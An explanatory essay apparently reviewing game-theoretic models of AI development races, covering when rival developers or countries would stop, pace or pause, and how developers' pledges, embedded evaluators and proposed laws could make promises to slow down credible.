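Suppose news takes two years on average to arrive. If trust is below 9%, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would probably get no response. Between 9% and 17%, there are two equilibria. Rational firms may stop immediately if each expects the other to, or they may race until disaster because neither is willing to stop first. Above 17%, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival would otherwise hold out, which limits the chance that two rational firms never stop. At 50% trust, that chance is at most 4.4%.

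These thresholds are low because the race is nearly certain to be fatal, so a firm loses little by trusting its rival. At a hazard of 60% a year, every equilibrium would be a race until disaster if trust were below 38%. The 4.4% figure applies only if both firms are rational. If each firm has a 50% chance of being the type that never stops, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them is. Disaster then follows whatever the other firm does.

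Faster detection can make matters worse before it makes them better. Here is what each plan is worth to a firm that gives its rival an 8.3% chance of being rational:

| Average delay in the news | Stop on an agreed date | Race on until the rival has provably stopped | Stop first | Never stop, against a rival that never stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| One year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
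| Six months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of three years, waiting for proof would mean years of dangerous racing, so rational firms can keep to an agreed date. With a delay of one year, waiting for proof becomes the better plan for both firms, and the agreement collapses. Stopping first still isn't worthwhile, so they race until disaster. With a delay of six months, stopping first is better than never stopping. Even then, Fudenberg and Koh's limit on the chance that two rational firms never stop is about 90%, so monitoring would have to be much faster to help much.

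### The argument that danger makes no difference

Tan argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of AGI, p the chance that it is safe, D each side's loss in a disaster, I the cost of deploying and S the share that goes to the side that comes second. The side that deploys first then expects

(1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

and the other expects

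SpV − (1 − p)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares going first with going second.

With V = 100, p = 70%, D = 200, I = 20 and S = 0, going first is worth −10 to A and going second −60, so A deploys even though it expects a loss. If D rises to 1,000, going first is worth −250 and going second −300, so A still prefers to go first by 50. Raising D also widens the "suicide region", the range of AGI values at which A deploys at an expected loss. The region runs from 29 to 114 when D is 200 and from 29 to 457 when D is 1,000.

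If A thinks its own AGI is safer than B's, greater danger makes A more eager to deploy. Suppose A thinks its own AGI has a 70% chance of being safe and B's has a 50% chance. Going first is better for A by 90 if a disaster means a loss of 200, and by 250 if it means a loss of 1,000. Tan therefore expects that "warning shots", accidents serious enough to cause alarm but not ruin, would do little to slow the race and might speed it up.

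But these comparisons assume that B will deploy if A doesn't. If neither deploys, both get zero, which is better than −10. So A would rather wait if it expected B to wait, and a worse disaster would strengthen that preference. Tan makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. A country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive if its enemy does the same, so the more destructive a war would be, the less willing the country is to strike first. He treats AGI differently because he assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating.

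His model also gives little guidance on how long to wait. In the model, safety improves with time, but he compares the payoffs at a single moment and leaves the best deployment date to later research.

Tan suggests two ways to close the suicide region. The winner could share the prize with the loser. In the first example, promising the loser 43% would raise the AGI value at which developers deploy from 29 to 200, the point at which the two sides together break even. Alternatively, a regulator could make developers post collateral that they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate. It would have to be twice each side's loss in a disaster, which is 400 in this example. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, though a smaller sum would still discourage unsafe deployment.

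### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, racing is better for each side whatever the other does, as in the game at the start when the risk of disaster was 20%. When the risk was 60%, that game was a *stag hunt*, in which each side holds back if it expects the other to.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, thinks that any agreement to hold back would be extremely unstable when superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at almost everything of economic value) is close. Another commentator, Hunter Ash, argued in 2026 that deterrence won't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, replies that the necessary chance may be much lower. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. A side that builds alone gains W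 if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't. The game turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt when the chance of doom exceeds

W/(W + D).

The threshold is 50% if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a side can't lose by pausing if its rival has paused too.

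A stag hunt makes an agreement possible, but each side still needs some confidence that the other will pause. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and doom −90. If the chance of doom is only just above 10%, a side should pause only if it is almost certain that its rival will. If the chance of doom is 15%, it should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to do so. That threshold falls to 44% when the chance of doom is 20%, and to 11% when it is 50%.

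The threshold also depends on how much decision-makers value winning relative to avoiding doom. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that superintelligence might save an ageing leader from dying of old age. If winning were four times as good as doom is bad, racing would remain a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of doom reached 80%.

Researchers disagree about which game countries are playing. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it is a trust dilemma. The usual case for an American race assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that, if so, a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over AI, and damage to liberal democracy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the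 United States and China, in which the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

Developers are racing, but that doesn't show whether they would stop if the technology threatened them all. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city can't learn what is in its own horse by watching its neighbours pull theirs in.

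### When would it pay countries to pause?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model of this choice. In the model, competition tempts developers to give up safety for speed, and knowing more about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. Developers choose only once, so none can see a rival stop and then respond.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also lets each side choose only once, but in its model a disaster can do more harm than winning does good. Two countries can either race, with a 15% risk of losing control, or pause to make their AI safe. Two equally capable countries each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%.

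What they do depends on how bad a disaster would be. If the winner takes everything and a safe win is worth 1, the paper's formulas give the following results for equal countries:

| Cost of a disaster | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses even if the other races |

If the loser of a safe race still got 0.3, the thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also lowers the thresholds, because racing is then less certain to bring victory.

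A large lead can instead result in the leader pausing while the follower races. Suppose one country would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and the loss from a disaster would be 2. The leader pauses even if the follower races, because it still has a 62% chance of winning. The follower races because that raises its chance from 12% to 38%. It would join the pause only if the loss from a disaster were at least 3.6.

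In this model, a country that pauses can still win, and whatever it then builds is perfectly safe, so pausing is closer to careful development than to a ban. If a moratorium meant that nobody got anything, equal countries would keep to it only if the harm from a disaster were at least 5.7, rather than 1.6. The 15% is also a rough estimate that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers.

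The paper argues that governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cites open letters, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern but doesn't measure whether leaders fear a disaster 1.6 times as much as they want to win. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay version of the paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

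### Why the models disagree

Tan, Roussel and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh all find that the gap between first and second place matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's market example, if a year's lead gave a firm 95% of the market instead of 73%, the upper bound would rise from 3.5 years to 5.5, and the chance of disaster by then would rise from 78% to 98%. One firm would then stop before the other, and neither would quite reach the bound. But a smaller gap doesn't by itself make the size of a disaster matter. In Tan's comparison, that size cancels out even if the loser gets 30% of the prize.

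The size of the loss from a disaster matters once A thinks B might wait. With Tan's original numbers, going first is worth −10 to A, while waiting is worth zero if B also waits and −60 if B deploys. A should therefore wait if it thinks B is more than 83% likely to wait. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000 instead of 200, this threshold falls to 17%. So a greater danger can make a rational developer more willing to wait, as long as its rival's decision is still open.

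Countries in Roussel and colleagues' model choose at the same time, so each can only guess what the other will do. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can show its rival that it has stopped, and the rival responds because the stop is permanent. If the firm could restart, its rival would have to keep watching it and might refuse to stop. But the firm would risk less by stopping first, since it could resume if its rival didn't follow. Fudenberg and Koh leave reversible stops to future research. Roussel and colleagues call their pause temporary, but since each country chooses only once, neither can agree to pause and then break the agreement.

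The delays that AI developers announced in 2026 lasted weeks or months, and whether a firm should slow down temporarily is a different question from whether it should stop for good. It is also hard to see how a company could prove that it would never train another advanced model, since new managers or owners could reverse the decision.

Developers also disagree about how dangerous the technology is, whereas both firms in *Racing to Ruin* know the hazard. Suppose B thinks the hazard is half as large as A thinks it is. If A stopped at 3.5 years in the market example, B would continue to 4.4 years. A would put the chance of disaster from that extra progress alone at 60%. A could no longer count on B to stop just because A had, even if B were perfectly rational and immediately saw that A had stopped.

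## Should the leader or the follower slow down while safety work catches up?

A developer that would never stop permanently may still agree to slow down until safety research catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms can change speed at any moment, and both risk disaster once the more advanced one passes the safety threshold. Pausing above the threshold doesn't end the danger, because existing models remain dangerous until safety research catches up with them.

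Let one unit of capability be what a firm gains in a year at full speed, and let the threshold rise at a speed g of 0.5 units a year. Each unit raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. Both firms discount future profits at 15% a year, and the hazard above the threshold is h a year, however far above it they are. (All rates compound continuously.)

If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both stay exactly on the threshold, profits grow by only 5% but nothing endangers them. Measured in years of current profit, the two paths are worth

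pacing: 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10

racing: 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + h) = 1/(0.05 + h).

At a hazard of 8% a year, racing is worth 7.7. Pacing is better for both firms whenever the hazard is above 5%.

That comparison assumes the firms choose together, so it does not give the condition for an equilibrium. Suppose A is ahead and on the threshold, and B will race whatever A does. If A slows to half speed, it loses 10 percentage points of annual growth with no offsetting gain, so slowing down is worthwhile for A only if the hazard is above 10%. If both firms slow down, each loses the same 10 points but regains 5, because its rival takes its profits only half as fast.

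Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. In the *racing profile*, both firms always go at full speed. In the *pacing profile*, firms that are level stay on the threshold, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and a firm that is ahead does whatever suits it best given that its rival is racing. With the numbers above, the hazard determines which plans are equilibria:

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium plans |
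|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only |

In general, the two boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the growth a firm gains from its own progress and β is the growth it loses from its rival's progress. If α were 50% and β were 40%, the lower boundary would still be 5%, but the upper one would be 25%. Stronger rivalry therefore widens the range in which firms could pace but may race because each expects the other to race.

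### Why the leader waits and the follower races

Suppose the hazard is 8% and A is on the threshold, three months ahead of B. If A paces at half speed while B races, B catches up after six months, and both pace from then on. Pacing is worth 9.8 years of current profit to A, compared with 7.7 for racing. A gives up its lead because B will slow down once the two are level.

A longer lead makes A less willing to wait, since it postpones that reward. If A is more than 3.9 years ahead, it prefers to race. The follower, B, therefore has a motive to hurry, because going slowly would push back the date on which both start pacing, and A might then decide not to wait.

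A is also less willing to pause when safety work is further behind. If the two firms are level but already above the threshold, they will pause if safety can catch up within 2.3 years, and otherwise they will race forever. They are reluctant to wait longer partly because waiting is itself dangerous, as a one-year pause at this hazard carries an 8% chance of disaster.

B's sprint is harmless in this model because the danger depends only on the leading firm and both firms share one safety threshold. But if A doesn't share its safety methods, B may reach the same capability knowing less about how to control it. In his scenario, Gan assumes that a follower's safety research yields half as much as the leader's. In a case that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader also waits while the follower races, but that follower is gambling on overtaking a more careful rival and doesn't intend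 to slow down afterwards. Before a leader lets its follower catch up, it should therefore find out whether the follower would then slow down.

### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety research helps because firms then give up less growth by keeping to a safe pace. If safety moved at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the boundaries would fall to 2% and 4%, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 8%. If it moved at 0.1, they would rise to 9% and 18%, and racing would be the only equilibrium at that hazard. But Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do, if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold.

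Firms' patience affects whether pacing is possible only if the hazard grows during the race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous years at the end. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point each year of the race. At a discount rate of 15%, the race is as bad for the firms as one with a constant hazard of 6.4%, so pacing is possible. At a discount rate of 25%, the equivalent hazard is only 4.4%, and pacing fails. So a developer whose investors want quick returns is a worse partner in a slowdown.

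A long lag between building a model and deploying it makes pacing harder, because a rival cannot see the model until then. How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which both can pace |
|---|---|
| 5.2% a year | 5 months |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| Above 10% | Any |

With the fiercer rivalry of 50% and 40%, the limit at an 8% hazard would be 17 months. A lag of about four months, like the one before Anthropic's general release of its Mythos-class models, would disrupt pacing in these examples only if the hazard were barely above the lower boundary. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model.

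Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. In the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, however, states that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win, although those that learn they are far apart compete less. Openness lowers the overall risk except when a small lead is likely to decide the contest, which is the case that worries people most about advanced AI.

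Even firms that cooperate perfectly may not choose the safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a firm's own progress is profitable enough, two firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by both staying on the threshold. The fiercer rivalry above, at a hazard of 8%, meets this condition. An agreement between developers to take turns holding back could therefore benefit both and still expose everyone else to disaster.

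### Should the follower stop instead?

*Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the follower should be the one to stop if it cannot win, and that it should prove it has stopped. The leader can then pause to make its system safer without fear of being overtaken. The follower loses the race either way, but it is more likely to survive if the leader pauses.

For this to be the follower's best move, the post requires that

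- the follower cannot catch up at current speeds,
- the leader will not slow down out of caution by enough to be overtaken,
- the follower would rather lose to the leader than have AI take over, and
- whoever reaches a critical capability first will control the world, so there is no consolation prize for coming second.

The follower doesn't need to expect the leader to respond, since even a small chance of a response lowers the risk with no downside. The leader must be able to tell whether the follower has resumed. It must also be confident that the follower couldn't catch up even if it did, and that no new method found during the pause would change this.

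The argument is valid under these conditions, but it is very sensitive to the follower's chance of winning. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to B, surviving as the loser is worth 20 and a disaster is worth nothing. The chance of disaster is 30%, or 20% if A pauses, and B thinks there is a 40% chance that A will answer its pause. Pausing lowers B's estimate of the risk to 26% and is worth 0.74 × 20 = 14.8. Racing with a chance p of overtaking A is worth

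0.7 × (20 + 80p),

which is more than 14.8 as soon as p exceeds 1.4%. If B were certain that A would respond, the limit would still be only 3.6%. Few followers in AI could honestly put their chances that low when a better training method might let them leapfrog the leader.

The limit rises to 23% if surviving as the loser is worth 80. So the leader's best way to persuade a follower to stop may be to promise to treat it well. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a version of this bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It finds that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, though when the rewards of supremacy are high, this depends on the size of the gap between the two sides.

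The condition about consolation prizes fails in ordinary competition between companies, because a developer a few months behind can earn almost as much as the leader and would lose those sales by stopping. If more than two developers are competing, all those behind the leader have to stop, and each would prefer that the others stop instead.

The leader may not respond as the post predicts, either. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, suppose the follower, B, stops for good while the hazard is 8%. Pacing is then worth 20 years of current profit to the leader, A, but racing is worth 33, so A races. A would have waited if B were still catching up, because A's restraint would have led B to hold back too. Once B has stopped, A no longer has that reason to wait, so B's decision to stop makes a disaster more likely.

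This result depends on the assumption that A's profits grow without limit as its technology improves. In the market example from *Racing to Ruin*, if a firm's rival never advances, the firm soon has most of the customers and stops earlier than it would in a close race. In the LessWrong post, the prize has a fixed size, so the leader loses little by delaying. Pausing from behind is therefore most promising when the leader is nearly certain of winning and has little to gain from winning sooner. The post recommends the strategy only for desperate situations and warns that it could make things worse in others. For example, racing harder would make it clearer that the follower cannot win, but also make the world more dangerous if the follower carried on anyway.

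### What a follower learns by waiting

A follower that cannot risk stopping might still wait before deploying the technology it has. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time how to use a risky technology more safely. Whether the weaker state waits to learn depends on how bad losing would be and how well its current technology works.

Suppose B counts a disaster as a loss of 100 and a win for A as a loss of L. If B deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Otherwise it fails harmlessly and A wins. If B waits, A wins 80% of the time, and otherwise B catches up and wins safely. B's expected loss is 20 + 0.4L if it deploys and 0.8L if it waits, so it waits as long as L is less than 50. If B's present technology had only a 10% chance of winning and the same 20% chance of causing a disaster, B would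 wait as long as L was less than 200, twice the loss from a disaster.

By slowing down, the leader (A) can make the contest safer or more dangerous, depending on the follower (B). If B is desperate and fairly capable, it may gamble while it is behind and become more careful once it has caught up, so A reduces the risk by letting it catch up. If B is weak or doesn't much mind losing, it waits while it is behind but is tempted to deploy once it catches up, so A increases the risk by slowing down.

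Better safety research can backfire for a similar reason. In the example, suppose researchers halve B's chance of causing a disaster to 10%, so that more of its attempts fail harmlessly. B now deploys if losing costs more than 33. If losing costs 40, B would have waited before the improvement but deploys after it, and the immediate danger from B rises from zero to 10%. If losing costs 60, B deploys in both cases and the improvement halves the danger. Stafford and colleagues call this effect risk compensation. It is strongest when rivals have been holding back their riskiest technology, so a safety advance may do more harm than good if it leads them to deploy that technology without protecting them from disaster.

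### When should a leader spend its lead?

A developer with a six-month lead can use that time only once, so it has to choose when to slow down. *Slowing AI*, a post on what its author calls "crunch time", argues that time is usually more valuable shortly before developers deploy critically dangerous models. By then, stronger models can help with safety research, and researchers know better what kind of system they have to make safe. Developers and governments may also take the danger more seriously. The author admits that nobody knows exactly how much more valuable this time is.

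According to the post, a law that slows AI now probably makes similar laws more likely later, but a lead that a developer gives up today won't be available when the most dangerous systems arrive. The post therefore objects to rules that slow only the leaders. A temporary ban on the largest training runs would let smaller developers catch up, whereas a higher price for computing power would slow everyone by a similar amount.

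Gan's scenario provides a test of the argument. In it, a laboratory working at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months. Three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability range, which the laboratory crosses in only the last three months. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later capability level by nearly two thirds.

On these numbers, and ignoring rivals and growth in computing power, a six-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 57%, while the same pause halfway through the range would lower it only to about 70%. The later pause helps less because the laboratory would already have run the risks of the first half without the knowledge gained from pausing, and it would spend the pause operating a dangerous model. This is a strong argument for slowing down early.

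But it assumes that safety research is equally productive at both dates. The later pause would do as well as the early one if safety research had become about 2.4 times as productive by then. In Gan's scenario, capabilities research becomes 3.2 times as productive over the same period because better models help with it. If safety research gained as much, the later pause would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 51% and would be the better choice. Whether to save a lead therefore depends more on how much AI speeds up safety research than on the general importance of the final months.

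Rivals complicate a slowdown whether it comes early or late. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and that supply shrinks as the gap closes. A leader can therefore pause for longer than the length of its lead before it is caught. But an early slowdown, even one that keeps the leader in front, shortens the time the follower would later need to catch up, so the leader can't pause for as long at the end without being caught.

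Slowing down late also carries a risk. Gan tests two domestic rules that slow the leader mainly in the last part of the period while the follower keeps racing. Both lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the chance for the world as a whole, because the follower can catch up when the technology is most dangerous. A leader that saves its lead for the end therefore still needs some way to stop the follower from racing during the slowdown.

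### What if safety research needs frontier models?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a fixed speed even if both firms have paused. Gan's equations allow the productivity of safety research to depend on how capable the AI systems are, but he keeps it constant in his calculations. If researchers can learn to control powerful systems only by working on them, a pause also slows the research that the firms are waiting for.

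Suppose, in the pacing example, that safety advances at 0.2 when the leading firm stands still and at 0.5 when it races, rising linearly with the firm's pace in between. The fastest pace at which a firm can stay on the threshold then falls from 0.5 to 0.29. Pacing is worth 8.2 years of current profit instead of 10, and it beats racing only if the hazard is above 7.1%.

The effect is larger for firms that are already above the threshold. If they are half a unit above it, safety now takes two and a half years to catch up instead of one. At a hazard of 8%, the longest wait they would accept shrinks from 2.3 years to eight months, so firms that would have paused for a year now race. If safety research stopped completely whenever capabilities research did, waiting would achieve nothing.

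That extreme case is unlikely, because a pause doesn't remove the models that already exist. A developer that holds back a finished model can study it during the delay, and what it learns about testing or controlling that model may apply to stronger ones. A pause therefore hinders safety work most when the developer doesn't yet have a model that shows the problem it is trying to solve. This is a reason to move in steps, pausing after each new model for as long as researchers are still learning from it.

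A pause also frees computing power for safety work. At full speed, Gan's laboratory spends half its computing power on making models more capable and 5% on safety. Moving that half to safety during a pause would give safety work 11 times as much computing power, though learning would be only 2.2 times as fast because his formula gives sharply diminishing returns. A six-month pause at the start would then lower the chance of catastrophe to about 37% instead of 57%. A leader that halts training but uses the spare chips to serve more customers would not get that benefit.

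If safety research depends on frontier models, the leader is in the best position to do it, because a follower has only weaker systems to study. Little safety knowledge would therefore be lost if a follower paused. If the leader paused and shared nothing, the follower would have to rediscover the same dangers after catching up. The leader could give outside researchers access to its model or publish its safety methods, but it would have to do so without revealing the methods that made the model more capable, since those would help the follower catch up sooner.

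## How can a developer make a promise to wait believable?

A leader that lets its follower catch up has only the follower's promise to slow down afterwards. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, because the maker must then keep it, whereas a threat does so when it fails and must be carried out. If developer B waits because developer A promised to wait too, A has to keep its promise just when it would gain the most from racing.

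B will therefore rely on A's promise only if B would find out that A had broken it, and if A would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Schelling noted that companies have a legal "right" to be sued. This right helps them borrow, because few people would lend money to a company they couldn't take to court.

Suppose both developers in the game at the start promise to wait, the chance of disaster is 20%, and a developer that breaks its promise is caught with probability p and given a penalty C. A gains an extra 30 by racing alone, so if p × C is above 30, A will keep its promise as long as it expects B to do the same. If B races, A gains 40 by racing too, so A will keep its promise whatever B does only if p × C is above 40. If only half of all breaches are detected, the penalty has to be above 60 in the first case and above 80 in the second.

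Schelling also suggested dividing a large promise into smaller ones. A developer might gain 30 by cheating throughout a six-month pause. If the two developers instead renew the pause each month after checking on each other, a cheater gains only about 5 before the other side responds, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter cheating.

### Should the promise depend on the rival?

If A commits to waiting whatever B does, and the risk of disaster is 20%, B will race and A will get nothing. A would do better to promise to match B's choice, because B would then get 50 by waiting and 40 by racing. For this to work, A has to see B's choice before acting, and B has to believe that A will keep its promise afterwards.

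At a 60% risk, the unconditional promise works because B does best to wait if A waits, so A doesn't have to monitor B. A developer can therefore promise more freely when the risk is high than when it is moderate.

A law can penalise both developers, so neither has to trust the other's intentions, but the authorities still have to discover breaches. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report one from May 2026. It suggests that this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents the law covers. If developers are unsure what they must report, a rival can't infer much from the lack of a report.

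### What developers have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models, used to include a promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety measures fell behind. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) recounts that Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

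The old promise depended only on Anthropic's safeguards, whereas the new one also depends on its rivals' progress. This makes some sense if the danger comes mainly from the leading developer, because a pause by anyone else would then do little good. But if A and B are a month apart and both follow this policy, neither has to pause, even though developers are most tempted to skimp on safety when a race is close. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as a significant lead, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken its promise.

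Anthropic could rewrite its old promise instead of breaking it. A policy that a company can change whenever it likes doesn't remove any of the company's options. A developer could make such a policy more reliable by promising six months' notice of any change, which would give rivals time to respond. The policy would also need some penalty for ignoring the notice period.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a promise suited to a follower. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", according to the copy of the Charter in *mission culture values*. OpenAI itself would have judged both the odds and whether the rival was safety-conscious enough.

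Altman (2026) does not repeat this promise in *Our principles*. OpenAI's chief executive says only that he expects periods when the company has to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also says OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its principles change, but he doesn't promise to announce changes in advance.

Meanwhile, developers have signed contracts that make it harder for them to wait. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. That is roughly $41 billion a year that Anthropic must pay even if it pauses. It could still delay a training run and use the chips to serve customers, but a long halt to new releases might leave it without enough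 revenue to cover these payments.

A developer could instead support its promise with a contract. Suppose A rents out its training chips for six months and would have to pay 35 to get them back early. If A would gain only 30 by racing, it has a reason to wait, and B could ask to see the lease. The arrangement fails if A can easily rent other chips.

Many recent statements are too vague for a developer to break. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* mentions a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after publicly calling for slower development. Neither company had promised to stop releasing them. If a developer agrees to "pace the frontier" without giving a speed or a date, its rivals don't know what to check.

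### Letting outsiders watch

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made the most concrete pledge of September 2026, committing Anthropic to give a team of independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks and called their access the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable.

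Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, replied "Dario is right", but he did not back any specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR. The next month, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

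Evaluators can make a promise to wait more believable even if they have no power to punish anyone. Suppose a developer could gain 30 by breaking its promise, but would lose 50 in customers, staff and reputation if the public found out. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected penalty is only 10, far less than the gain. If evaluators raise that chance to 70%, the expected penalty becomes 35, and the developer will keep its promise as long as it expects its rival to do the same.

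That assumes the evaluators can see enough and are free to report it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised. He thinks this is partly because even well-meaning developers have trade secrets to protect. If the arrangement is voluntary, a developer planning to break its promise could also send the evaluators home first, though their departure would warn its rivals.

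Evaluators also need definite rules to check. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that OpenAI now prepares a safety case, an explicit argument that its precautions are adequate, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. An evaluator could easily confirm that OpenAI wrote the document before the run began, but would find it harder to judge whether the argument was good.

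### A proposed law and a proposed agreement

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal to bind developers more tightly. In the second part of his essay, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the laws Amodei wants. Developers would have to assess a new model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, before they considered releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds that developers could pass only if their safety measures had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on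 computing power, but he doesn't say what the thresholds should be. States could pass stricter laws, and developers that followed the rules could still be sued for harm they caused through carelessness.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people's control over the future is a reason to limit superintelligence as well as to build AI.

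They suggest combining perplexity with other tests to judge where a model stands relative to the limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore use such techniques to make its model more capable without approaching the limit.

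| | Amodei's law | OpenAI's shared limits |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | A qualified agency | The developers, by agreement |
| Where the first one lies | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who checks | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| What happens to a violator | Regulators can block its models | Not specified |

By Schelling's standard, OpenAI's proposal isn't yet a commitment, because a violation might go unnoticed and would carry no penalty. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI did promise to publish its own perplexity figures, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code.

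An agreement between developers might also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. Amodei thinks that, for this reason, some useful kinds of coordination would need the government's help. Altman said in September that companies don't need to wait for a new law or an exemption before taking steps to reassure the public. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats the legal risk as one that developers can reduce.

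### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

Amodei's speed limit would stop a developer from using a much more capable new model to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a similar rule for itself, with a wait of only 14 days. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments and says it may lengthen this wait. Starting small is sensible, given Schelling's advice, but rivals can't rely much on the rule if Anthropic can drop it at any time.

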